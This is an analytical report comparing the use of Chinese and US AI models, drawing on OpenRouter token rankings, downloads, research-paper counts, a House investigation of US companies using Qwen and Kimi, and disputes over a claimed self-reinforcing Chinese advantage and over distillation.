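| Source of the tokens | Trillion tokens a day | Period | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | over 140 | March 2026 | National total, including consumer apps and generated video |
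| ByteDance's Doubao | over 120 | April 2026 | All use of the model, including video |
| Google's Gemini | about 14 | October–December 2025 | Use through APIs |
| OpenAI | about 8.6 | October 2025 | Use through its API |
| Microsoft | over 2.7 | First half of 2025 | Over 500 trillion tokens in six months |
| OpenRouter | 1.0 | Late November 2025 | Platform total |
| OpenRouter | 2.9 | 16–22 March 2026 | Platform total |

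In late 2025, Google's and OpenAI's APIs together processed about 22 tokens for every one on OpenRouter. Some tokens are included in both figures, since a request to Gemini through OpenRouter also reaches Google, but too few to change the comparison.

Menlo Ventures' *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year* (2026) estimated OpenRouter's volume in May 2026 at 15–30% of Google's, 20–40% of OpenAI's and probably more than half that of Azure Foundry, Microsoft's service for running models. OpenRouter was then processing about 4.1 trillion tokens a day, which implies 14–27 trillion a day for Google, 10–21 trillion for OpenAI and probably less than 8.2 trillion for Foundry. Menlo Ventures wrote of "all of Google's" tokens, but the low end of the implied range for Google is no higher than Google's API volume several months earlier, so the estimate probably left out the Gemini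 app and the AI answers in Google Search. Menlo Ventures also owns shares in OpenRouter, which gives it a reason to make the platform look large.

OpenRouter has since grown quickly, to 30 trillion tokens a day in the week of 16–22 November. That is twice Google's API volume a year earlier, but Google's volume has surely grown too, so OpenRouter's current share is unclear.

Chinese models' first lead on OpenRouter, 1.18 trillion tokens in the week of 9–15 February, was tiny compared with these volumes. At the rates in the table, Google's API processed that many tokens in two hours and Doubao in 14 minutes. A small difference in usage outside OpenRouter could therefore outweigh this lead, whether it favoured Chinese or US models.

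Chinese models may lead the world in tokens if use inside China is counted. But the US figures in the table leave out ChatGPT and Google's consumer products, and the Chinese total includes a lot of video. Yang writes that a single generated video can use tens of millions of tokens. At 20 million each, three million videos a day would account for half of Doubao's volume. Comparing the Chinese total with American text requests would be weak evidence of which country's models people use more.

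### Which users OpenRouter misses

OpenRouter's customers run software that calls models, and they pay by the token or use free variants. Its figures don't include people who open ChatGPT in a browser. Web traffic is a better guide to their use. RAND, a US research organization, found that US models received 93% of visits in August 2025, which leaves at most 7% for Chinese models.

The next table shows how each kind of missing use affects the comparison. If the missing use is mostly of American models, leaving it out makes Chinese models look more popular than they are, and the last column is marked "Chinese models".

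| Use outside OpenRouter | Evidence | Its absence favors |
|---|---|---|
| US developers' own APIs | Google and OpenAI had 22 times OpenRouter's volume in late 2025 | Chinese models |
| Chinese developers' own APIs and Chinese clouds | Part of China's 140 trillion tokens a day | US models |
| US clouds | They sell GPT, Claude and Gemini, but also run Chinese open-weight models | Probably Chinese models |
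| Flat-rate subscriptions for coding agents | Claude and ChatGPT plans bypass OpenRouter | Probably Chinese models |
| Private hosting | Possible only with open weights, and many of the best open models are Chinese | US models |
| Consumer apps outside China | US models had 93% of web visits worldwide | Chinese models |
| Consumer apps in China | Doubao alone uses over 120 trillion tokens a day, though not all through apps | US models |

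OpenRouter probably overstates the Chinese share of AI use outside China but may understate it for the world as a whole. Outside China, private hosting is the only large category missing from OpenRouter's data that clearly favors Chinese developers. In mainland China, nearly all the missing use involves Chinese models, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there.

### Private hosting and the House investigation

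OpenRouter's rankings don't count use by companies that download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on their own or rented servers. The most detailed evidence of such use in the United States comes from a 20 November report by the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026). The committees opened their inquiry in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three companies provided documents and briefed committee staff, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

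Airbnb told the committees that it runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

This use affects many people but involves relatively few tokens. If each exchange or summary needed one request of the average size on OpenRouter in late 2025, Airbnb's two systems would use about 2.1 billion tokens a day, equal to 0.07% of OpenRouter's daily volume in March. Roughly a thousand programmers with coding agents could use the same amount. Many companies like Airbnb could therefore adopt Chinese models privately without changing the token totals much.

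DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the company had put 25 Chinese model families to "non-trivial" use, meaning it had spent at least $5,000 running each one. The total was therefore at least $125,000, a small amount for a company of DoorDash's size. The count is better evidence that its engineers try Chinese models freely than that the company depends on them. DoorDash said replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately.

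The third case is Composer 2, the coding model that Anysphere built on Moonshot AI's Kimi. The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product, which would make such origins easier to trace.

The three cases can't show how common Chinese models are among US businesses. The chairs describe them as "illustrative, not exhaustive", and at least one of the companies, Airbnb, was already known to use Chinese models. In a letter of 29 April, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China reminded Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, that he had called Qwen "fast and cheap" when explaining why the company relied on it over American alternatives.

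The investigation also shows why company revenue is a poor measure of adoption. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so their use would be missing from Alibaba's sales. A company that uses Claude, however, has to pay Anthropic or a cloud that sells it. Revenue comparisons therefore understate the use of Chinese models, as web visits do. Revenue is better evidence of which developers can profit from their models, and the chairs write that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with state support.

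The chairs' main argument concerns security and dependence rather than market share. They compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American phone carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairs also accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists their recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and a national effort to build American open-weight models. They say companies adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the leading American ones, which is consistent with OpenRouter's figures.

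Individuals can host models too. In *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, the software company Mozilla.ai criticizes OpenRouter's 100-trillion-token study for reporting a decline in the use of models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Such models can run on a laptop or a home graphics card, where OpenRouter can't count them. The objection is sound, although Mozilla.ai doesn't estimate how much local use there is and promotes its own tool for tracking such use.

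### Downloads, research papers and business spending

Other measures cover people who may never use OpenRouter. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) examined which models researchers use in their papers. Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a US expense-management company that tracks what its customers spend on AI. The House report gives a figure for downloads from the leading repository of open models, evidently Hugging Face.

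| Population | Unit | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter customers | Tokens | 16–22 March 2026 | Leading Chinese models 36%, leading US models 17% |
| Visitors to AI models' websites (RAND) | Visits | August 2025 | US models 93% |
| Users of the leading open-model repository | Downloads | About a year to late 2026 | Chinese models 41% |
| Researchers who used one model family (Dunivin) | Papers | January–June 2026 | Chinese models about 27%, US models about 66% |
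| Researchers with no observed link to China (Dunivin) | Papers, statistically adjusted | 2026 | Chinese open-weight models 9.2% |
| Businesses that spend on AI (Ramp) | Businesses | July 2026 | 6.1% pay for model-serving platforms |

The download figure is the closest to OpenRouter's, but it covers only models that people can download. It excludes Claude and the main GPT models, so 41% is a share of the market for open models and doesn't measure how large that market is. Downloads also don't measure use, because one company might download a model once and run it for a year, while an automated test system might download the same files every night.

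Hugging Face also counts derivatives, the modified versions that other people make from a model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives in March 2026, the most of any model family. This shows that developers often adapt Qwen, but many derivatives may have few users.

eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reports a16z's claim that 80% of developers who use open-source tools build with Chinese models. That figure covers only developers who use such tools. If they were a quarter of all developers, 80% of them would be a fifth of all developers.

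Dunivin's study is especially useful here because it includes proprietary models and separates users by country. It searched 21 million articles for the names of AI models, then used trained classifiers to remove false matches. "Solar", for example, is the name of a language model but usually refers to energy. The classifiers also removed papers that only mentioned a model or used one to help with the writing. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

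About 60% of these papers used models from several families, often to compare them, so a model's presence doesn't show that researchers preferred it. The clearest evidence of preference comes from papers that used only one family. In 2026, 44.2% of these single-family papers used GPT and 22.0% used Qwen. Chinese models made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices, or about 27% of all single-family papers.

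Much of that use came from China. Dunivin estimates that Chinese open-weight models appeared in 37.1% of single-family papers with authors at Chinese institutions, compared with 9.2% of those with no observed link to China. OpenRouter's customers are mostly outside China, so the 9.2% figure is the better comparison. It is far below the leading Chinese models' 36% share on OpenRouter in March, but papers published in spring 2026 often describe work done with models from 2025.

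Ramp's figure shows that the share of businesses paying for model-serving platforms, which offer open-weight models including Chinese ones, rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July. It doesn't identify which country's models those businesses use. Some may use only American models, and a company that runs Qwen on its own servers, as Airbnb does, could be missing from the count. The increase is more informative than the level because it suggests that more businesses were looking beyond the main US developers.

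### US companies on OpenRouter

According to Quartz's (2026) summary of a July 2026 CNBC report, US companies had sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week since 8 February, with a peak of 46%. The share averaged 11% over the year before the surge and 4.5% from January to June 2025. Chu attributed a range of 6–13% to CNBC for February. The 11% average falls within that range, so the range may describe US companies in the months before February.

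These figures show that American customers took part in the February surge. US accounts used about 47% of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025. If that share held in the week of 9–15 February, they processed about 6.6 trillion tokens. At a 30% share, Chinese models received at least 2 trillion of those, about half the published Chinese total for that week. Agents may have been an important part of this traffic. Yang quotes OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, as saying Chinese models were "disproportionately represented" in agent workflows run by US companies.

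A chart from mid-July shows a higher share. Benzinga's *Chinese AI Models Overtake US Rivals* attributes the chart to The Kobeissi Letter, a market commentator on X, and reports that Chinese models accounted for a record 58% of the tokens used by US companies. The share had nearly tripled since mid-January and briefly reached 63% in the first week of July. eWeek cites Bloomberg for a similar figure of roughly 60%.

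A weekly share of 58% can't be a record if the share was 63% two weeks earlier, so the chart may show a moving average. For example, a week at 63% followed by two at 55.5% gives a three-week average of 58%. All three weeks would fall in July or the last days of June, probably too late for CNBC's figures, which Quartz reported on 7 July. The 46% and 58% can therefore both be right if use of Chinese models jumped at the start of July. Such a jump would be large but not unusual for OpenRouter, where the top-nine Chinese share of the whole platform fell by 26 percentage points in two weeks in April.

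Different definitions could also explain the gap. For example, CNBC may have counted only business accounts, while the chart counted everyone with an American billing address. The chart may also have shown the whole platform and been mislabeled. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026) gives Chinese models more than 60% of all OpenRouter traffic at about the same time, almost the same as their share among US companies. If both figures are correct and US accounts still had 47% of tokens, Chinese models had at least 62% of the tokens from other countries, and American companies would be choosing models much as OpenRouter's other customers do.

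The accounts of the July chart also differ on when Chinese models overtook American ones among US companies. Benzinga's report implies July, but Wallstreetcn says March. A March date is compatible with CNBC's peak of 46% only if US models had a smaller share, which would leave at least 8% of tokens for other models, possibly including anonymous ones such as Hunter Alpha. Both dates conflict with The Asia Business Daily's claim that American users were already choosing Chinese models more often in February.

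### Whether OpenRouter is an early sign

Tunguz argues that OpenRouter is an early sign of wider AI use, calling it "close to the API frontier" though not the whole AI economy. Its customers can compare prices and results every day and switch models almost at once. A large company with a year-long contract and a security review for each new supplier takes longer. If both kinds of customer eventually prefer the same models, the change will show up on OpenRouter first.

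Some later events fit this account. Chinese models' share among US companies on OpenRouter passed 30% in February. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that Lindy, an AI assistant startup, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek in June. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was also switching to Chinese models to cut costs. Ramp's figure rose by only 1.6 percentage points over the same months.

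The research papers are also consistent with this explanation if they lag model use by several months. Chinese open-weight models had a 9.2% share in papers with no link to China, close to the 11% average among US companies on OpenRouter before the surge. Researchers and companies would then have made similar choices in 2025, and timing would partly explain the large gap in 2026. Papers from 2027 will be a better test, because timing can't explain the gap if researchers outside China still use Chinese models in only about a tenth of them.

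But OpenRouter doesn't always show changes in AI use before other sources do. Chesky was already praising Qwen in October 2025, when Chinese developers had only about a fifth of the platform's tokens. OpenRouter's rankings can also be misleading. xAI lost half its share within a month of leading the platform in November 2025, and Tunguz (2025) notes that most models there lose 60–70% of their users within the first month. A week or two in first place often means only that many people are trying a model, so the February lead was weak evidence of a lasting preference at the time. The current run of more than thirty weeks is much better evidence, at least among OpenRouter's customers.

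Other AI users may not follow OpenRouter's customers to Chinese models, mainly because OpenRouter attracts people who care about price. It displays prices side by side, offers free variants and lets customers choose among competing hosts of open-weight models. Customers who want only Claude or GPT gain less from this and have more reason to buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Even for large companies, Menlo Ventures bases its case for OpenRouter partly on price, arguing that employees could use cheaper models for easier tasks.

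Developers who use OpenRouter evidently choose different models from those who buy directly from Google and OpenAI. In mid-June, the three most-used models on OpenRouter were DeepSeek V4 Flash, MiniMax M3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, while Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranked 12th and 13th, according to the South Korean outlet Digital Today. Yet Menlo Ventures had estimated a few weeks earlier that Google and OpenAI each processed at least two and a half times as many tokens as all of OpenRouter. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.5 ranked lower partly because both companies spread their traffic over several models.

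Nielsen ratings, the standard measure of American television audiences, come from households recruited to represent the viewing public. OpenRouter's customers select themselves, so Minevich's description of it as the closest thing the AI industry has to a Nielsen rating is misleading. In Ramp's data, 6.1% of businesses paid for model-serving platforms. If those businesses sent 58% of their tokens to Chinese models, the others sent none, and every business used the same number of tokens, the Chinese share would be only 3.5%. The true share must be higher, because businesses can also use Chinese models on large clouds or their own servers. Even so, Chinese models could have a majority of the tokens on OpenRouter and only a small share among businesses in general.

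Even OpenRouter's price-conscious customers adopted Chinese models in large numbers only after the models became good enough for coding and after agents began using far more tokens, so low prices alone didn't cause the surge.

Other companies may become more price-conscious as their AI use grows. Lindy's chief executive, Flo Crivello, said that Anthropic had been the company's largest expense, greater than the payroll for more than two dozen employees, and that DeepSeek was "just 10x cheaper". Whether or not it uses OpenRouter, a company that spends as much on AI as on staff has much more to gain from comparing prices and switching than one that pays a few hundred dollars a month for subscriptions.

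## Testing the claim of a self-reinforcing advantage

Customers who can switch models in minutes can leave Chinese models as quickly as they arrived, unless heavy use makes those models better or harder to replace. Reuters' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead* reported in March 2026 that a US congressional advisory body had found such a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage" for China's open-source AI. OpenRouter's figures give this claim little support, since at least seven developers held first place between February and November. Companies that run Chinese models on their own servers also send the developers no data and often pay them nothing.

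### What the March report was

The story was based on *Two Loops*, a 23 March paper by Luong, a senior policy analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. Its staff prepared the paper to support the commissioners' deliberations. Reuters attributed the findings to the commission itself, although the paper carries a disclaimer that publication doesn't necessarily mean the commission or any of its members endorses it.

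Reuters put "self-reinforcing competitive advantage" in quotation marks, but the phrase appears in neither the paper nor Luong's key findings on the commission's website. The closest wording is that China's open-model strategy and its manufacturing dominance are "mutually reinforcing". Reuters also interviewed the commission's vice-chair, Michael Kuiken, so the phrase may have come from that interview or from a press statement. In the published quotes, Kuiken made the narrower claim that China's lead in deploying embodied AI, which controls robots and other machines, "compounds itself" over time.

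Reuters added the story's background sentence about Chinese models dominating OpenRouter's rankings. Luong names OpenRouter only in an endnote, which cites a rankings page as of 8 December 2025, nine weeks before the first week of the Chinese lead. The endnote accompanies a passage on why Chinese and US token counts are not comparable. Luong doesn't discuss the overtaking, although the paper cites sources as recent as 13 March 2026 and mentions GLM-5.

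The story also applied a version of a16z's 80% figure to all US AI startups. Luong calls the figure a "rough estimate" by one of the firm's partners.

### The two loops, premise by premise

Luong describes a digital loop and a physical loop. The digital loop has four steps:

1. Chinese developers release good models with open weights and charge low prices.
2. Outside developers download the models and build on them.
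3. This outside work makes Chinese models better.
4. Better models attract more users, who build on them in turn.

The evidence for the first two steps is strong. Luong's count of models in a database from the research group Epoch AI shows that the number of open Chinese models grew about tenfold, from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the US total roughly tripled, from 213 to 622. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 had the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in early 2026, but a million tokens cost $1.20 on Kimi and $4.81 on GPT, assuming three input tokens for every output token. Chinese models also led in downloads, and developers published derivatives of them at nearly twice the rate for US models.

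The third step has much less support. Luong's best example is a video-captioning model that ByteDance built from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. It became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. ByteDance clearly gained from Alibaba's work, but for the advantage to reinforce itself, Alibaba would also have had to use ByteDance's changes to improve the next Qwen. Luong gives no evidence that it did. Luong also gives no evidence that Alibaba improved Qwen using DeepSeek's Qwen derivative, which DeepSeek claims can outperform OpenAI's o1-mini.

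Luong answers that the benefit goes to Chinese labs as a group. They can refine one another's models without paying for the first and most expensive stage of training, and techniques spread quickly among them. But US companies can download the same weights and read the same technical reports. Anysphere, for example, built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5. Luong notes that mixture-of-experts designs and step-by-step reasoning, both of which DeepSeek helped popularize, are now standard in leading models everywhere. This sharing would give China an advantage over the United States only if Chinese developers benefited more from it than American ones.

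The physical loop works as follows:

1. Open models let factories, logistics firms and robot makers use AI cheaply.
2. Their machines produce data that nobody can collect from the internet.
3. Developers use the data to improve their models.
4. Factories and robot makers find more uses for the improved models, which produces more data.

To illustrate this loop, Luong describes a factory in Guangdong where AI checks products using images from high-definition cameras. The system cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. In robotics, a Shanghai laboratory adapted a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to control robots, and the robot makers AgiBot and Fourier published training data for others to use.

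These examples show that factories and robots can use AI and produce data, but not that the data improved a model that other companies then adopted. Luong also reports obstacles. Chinese law restricts the sharing of personal data, and Tang Jie, a cofounder of Z.ai, described China's high-quality data in 2025 as "fragmented and scattered".

Even if the physical loop works, it can hardly explain the lead on OpenRouter. Luong expects it to run mainly on small models that companies adapt to one task. The Chinese models that led OpenRouter in February had between 230 billion and a trillion parameters, and people used them largely for programming. Production-line data, such as pictures of faulty parts, wouldn't obviously make a model like MiniMax M2.5 better at fixing bugs in code.

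Luong is also more cautious about the results than the Reuters story suggests. The paper says China's success with open models has "not yet clearly translated into market share gains" in applications such as chatbots and video generators. ChatGPT's website had more than twelve times as many visits as DeepSeek's in December 2025. The paper also leaves open whether China chose open models as a strategy or turned to them because US export controls limited its access to advanced chips.

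### Who receives the data

Whether the developer of a popular open-weight model can learn from its users and improve it depends on who runs the model. If a programmer in Ohio uses M2.5 through OpenRouter, the request may go to DigitalOcean, which has its own copy of the weights. The programmer's text then passes through both companies, but nothing in this process sends it to MiniMax in Shanghai.

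| Who runs the model | Who receives the request | What the developer can learn | What the developer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent host, through OpenRouter | OpenRouter and the host | Public figures, such as token counts | No automatic share |
| The developer, through OpenRouter | OpenRouter and the developer | The text, if its terms let it keep the text | The token price, if there is one |
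| The customer, on its own servers | The customer | Nothing, unless the customer reports back | Usually nothing |

Developers don't learn from every request that reaches their own servers either. OpenRouter sorts hosts into three groups: those that don't routinely store requests, those that may keep them only to prevent abuse, and those that keep them for a stated period and may in some cases train on them. Customers can use their account settings to exclude hosts that may train on their text, and a company with confidential code has an obvious reason to do so.

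OpenRouter's weekly chart doesn't show how a model's tokens divide among its hosts, so outsiders can't calculate how much text Chinese developers receive. The amount could be large for some models. The busiest of GLM-5's five hosts in December charged Z.ai's list price, so it may well have been Z.ai. But leonliao estimates that customers outside China used about three times as many tokens on Chinese open models as customers in China did, and American and other foreign hosts compete for that foreign use.

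Anonymous test models probably give developers the most data. Xiaomi's Hunter Alpha, for example, processed more than a trillion tokens while it was anonymous, equivalent to over 150 million requests of the average size in late 2025. Independent hosts couldn't download the weights, so the traffic must have gone to servers that Xiaomi owned or arranged. If the terms allowed Xiaomi to study the requests, it could have seen where agents failed and fixed those weaknesses before the official release. But this advantage comes from keeping the weights private during the test, and US developers can test their models the same way.

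In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to the same commission in April, Lohn (2026) explained that even major US companies use Chinese models because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive information to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Private hosting helps Chinese models spread, but their developers can't learn from that use because they don't receive the data.

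### Whether use leads to more use

Popularity could also reinforce itself through lock-in, where customers stay because leaving is difficult, but developers can easily switch models on OpenRouter. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*, an investor research report, describes the models there as "interchangeable intelligence" and argues that developers choose the best-priced model that is good enough for each task. This may overstate how similar the models are, but it fits how often the most-used model changed.

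| Period in 2026 | Most-used model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February–15 March | MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax |
| 16–22 March | MiMo-V2-Pro | Xiaomi |
| 30 March–5 April | Qwen3.6 Plus (free) | Alibaba |
| Late August | Ox Alpha (GLM-5.3-Flash) | Z.ai |
| 31 August–6 September | Hy4-preview | Tencent |
| Mid-September | GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI |
| 16–22 November | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek |

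Despite its gaps, the table includes seven models from seven developers. The changes could also be very fast. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that Hy4-preview's use rose 379% in a week to 14.7 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.1 trillion the week before. By mid-September, an OpenAI model was first.

MiniMax had been in first place for five weeks when Xiaomi overtook it within days of releasing MiMo-V2-Pro, which suggests that popularity did not protect MiniMax from its rivals. Sacra's list of the leading Chinese developers in the summer has DeepSeek first with 3 trillion tokens a day, followed by Tencent, Xiaomi and Z.ai. MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which had the two most-used Chinese models in February, are not on it.

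However, six of the seven developers in the table are Chinese, so China as a whole might still have a self-reinforcing lead. In weekly totals, such a lead can look the same as one that lasts for other reasons. If low prices alone win Chinese models 55% of tokens, the models will get 55% every week while they stay cheap, whatever their share was the week before. If popularity also attracts more use, an unusually high share in one week should raise the share in later weeks.

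Alibaba's free offer of Qwen3.6 Plus provides a rough test because it gave Chinese models a large temporary boost. The leading Chinese models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 43% in the last week of March, just before the offer, to 48% in the first week of April. Two weeks later, when neither version of Qwen3.6 Plus was in the top nine, their share was 22%, and US models were briefly ahead. The top-nine totals exaggerate such swings, but there is no sign that the extra use in early April led to a larger share for Chinese models afterward.

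Two weeks is too short to test the slower part of Luong's digital loop, in which outside work leads to better models. If that part were powerful, the quality gap between Chinese and US models should keep shrinking. Luong says the gap narrowed dramatically in 2025, but also cites an Epoch AI analysis that put the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months. Lohn put the lag at about half a year in April 2026. These estimates are too rough to reveal a small change, but they don't suggest that the loop is quickly closing the gap. Keeping pace with US developers that have far more computing power is still an achievement, and open collaboration may partly explain it.

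### How popularity could still help

Popularity could still help Chinese AI companies in ways that weekly token counts don't capture, most plausibly through reputation. Developers who have had good results with one Chinese model may try the next one sooner. This could explain why MiniMax's combined use held steady into April even as M2.5 declined, and why both Z.ai and MiniMax returned to the top of the rankings with later models. The same pattern would appear, though, if customers had no loyalty and these companies kept making good, cheap models.

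Revenue from OpenRouter is a weaker argument. At list prices, customers would have paid at most about $1.8 million for all the tokens M2.5 processed there in February, and MiniMax received only part of that. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January, according to Luong. If popularity finances better models, it probably does so mainly by impressing investors. The listing came a month before M2.5, so the February lead can't have caused it, but the lead could make future fundraising easier.

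Luong similarly argues that widely downloaded models helped MiniMax and Moonshot AI attract engineers. This seems reasonable, since talented people like to work on products that others use. But the paper doesn't give the number of engineers who joined, or compare these companies with Chinese developers that kept their models closed.

Derivatives could help the original developer even when no data comes back. When someone publishes an adapted version of Qwen, Alibaba's engineers can examine it and copy what works. Private derivatives such as Airbnb's customized Qwen don't offer this benefit, but they create some lock-in because the company would have to repeat its adaptation and testing on a replacement model. Siemens may end up in a similar position. Reuters quoted its chief executive, Roland Busch, as saying in March that there were "no disadvantages" to using Chinese open-source models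 to train the company's industrial AI.

Companies that depend on Chinese models also have a reason to defend access to them. Science and Technology Daily's *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide* (2026) reports that the Little Tech Association, a group of nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies, asked the White House not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta followed with letters against premature regulation of open models in general. Wider use can therefore make a ban less likely, which protects future use. This is probably the clearest feedback effect so far, although it works through politics and doesn't improve the models.

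Lohn suggests another way China could benefit without a self-reinforcing loop. In this account, US companies are racing to build the most capable AI, while China is trying to reach as many users as possible. Free models that are good enough for most work take customers from US developers and reduce American influence as a supplier. This would hurt US companies even if Chinese developers didn't learn or earn anything from it.

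### Distillation as a rival explanation

US officials instead attribute Chinese models' ability to compete to distillation, in which a developer trains its own "student" model on answers from a strong "teacher" model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and made 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen.

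A team pays for each answer only once and can reuse it as often as it likes. A student model can pick up selected skills this way but not everything its teacher can do, and training it still takes considerable computing power. The practice isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. Lohn told the commission that it was unclear whether US laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage cover the practice.

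On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the most serious accusation so far in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. All six companies had popular models on OpenRouter in early 2026. The agencies called distillation the "core" of the companies' AI development and not just a supplement to it.

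The public document doesn't establish that distillation was the main cause of Chinese progress, though the agencies may well have evidence they can't publish. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's separate disclosures measure how much distillation contributed. The number of distilled tokens is a poor guide to their effect. By Luong's figures, Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens, so 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.03% of the total, but a small amount of well-chosen material can matter a great deal late in training, as the Shanghai researchers' use of 10,750 examples suggests. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled answers and compare the results.

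The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1 came out, so it can't have helped to train the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

China rejected the accusation the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning crediting China's progress to technological "self-reliance". According to Chen and Li, China's commerce ministry instead called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported that the ministry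 had already said in July that many US companies distilled Chinese models.

In effect, the ministry defended distillation as normal rather than denying that Chinese companies do it. Chinese officials had taken a similar position in private talks that July, AsiaOne reports, and said they were open to acting in cases of intellectual-property theft. A US official familiar with those talks said Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

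The narrower view is more convincing on the public evidence. M2.5's low running cost, for example, comes largely from its mixture-of-experts design, which a developer can't get by training on another model's answers. Distillation could still account for much of the models' skill at coding. The Business Times' *Silicon Valley divided over restricting Chinese AI* (2026) credits part of China's progress to its embrace of open source. The two explanations are compatible, because a developer can improve a model with answers from American models and then win users by releasing the weights.

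If distillation matters most, though, Chinese progress depends more on continued American progress than on the popularity of Chinese models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's conclusion that China can "never get ahead" this way goes too far, because Chinese developers also make advances of their own. The two explanations could be tested if US companies managed to block most distillation. Chinese models should then fall further behind if Washington is right, but keep improving if Luong is right about the digital loop.

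### Moves away from open weights

The digital loop also depends on Chinese developers continuing to release good models, which their government may limit. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss possible restrictions on the most advanced models, both closed and open. The restrictions might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect.

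In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had suggested how such rules could work. Developers would only have to file a notice before releasing basic open-source tools. More advanced technology would need a security review, and developers would have to keep the most sensitive models private or offer them only within China. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought the rules might be about to change because models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were so close to the best in the world.

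Some companies had already kept their strongest models closed. Luong's paper lists Qwen3-Max as the leading Chinese model of 2025 by computing power, training data and size, but Alibaba sold access to it without releasing the weights. Alibaba could therefore attract developers with its smaller open models and charge for its best one. In September, however, Jing (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms deepen open source push amid AI pacing debate* that Chinese companies were pressing ahead with open-source tools.

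US developers have also moved both toward and away from open models. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and Nvidia released Nemotron 3 in March 2026. Meta, once the leading American supporter of open models, reportedly planned to keep its next major model closed, partly because it feared that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers had used its Llama models to catch up. Meta's retreat left Chinese developers with less competition in open models, an advantage that did not come from how many people used their models.

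If a Chinese developer kept its model's weights closed, every request to the model would go to servers it owns or controls, so the developer could learn more from its users and collect all the revenue. But it would lose the independent hosts whose competition keeps prices low, and customers such as Airbnb that want to run the model themselves.
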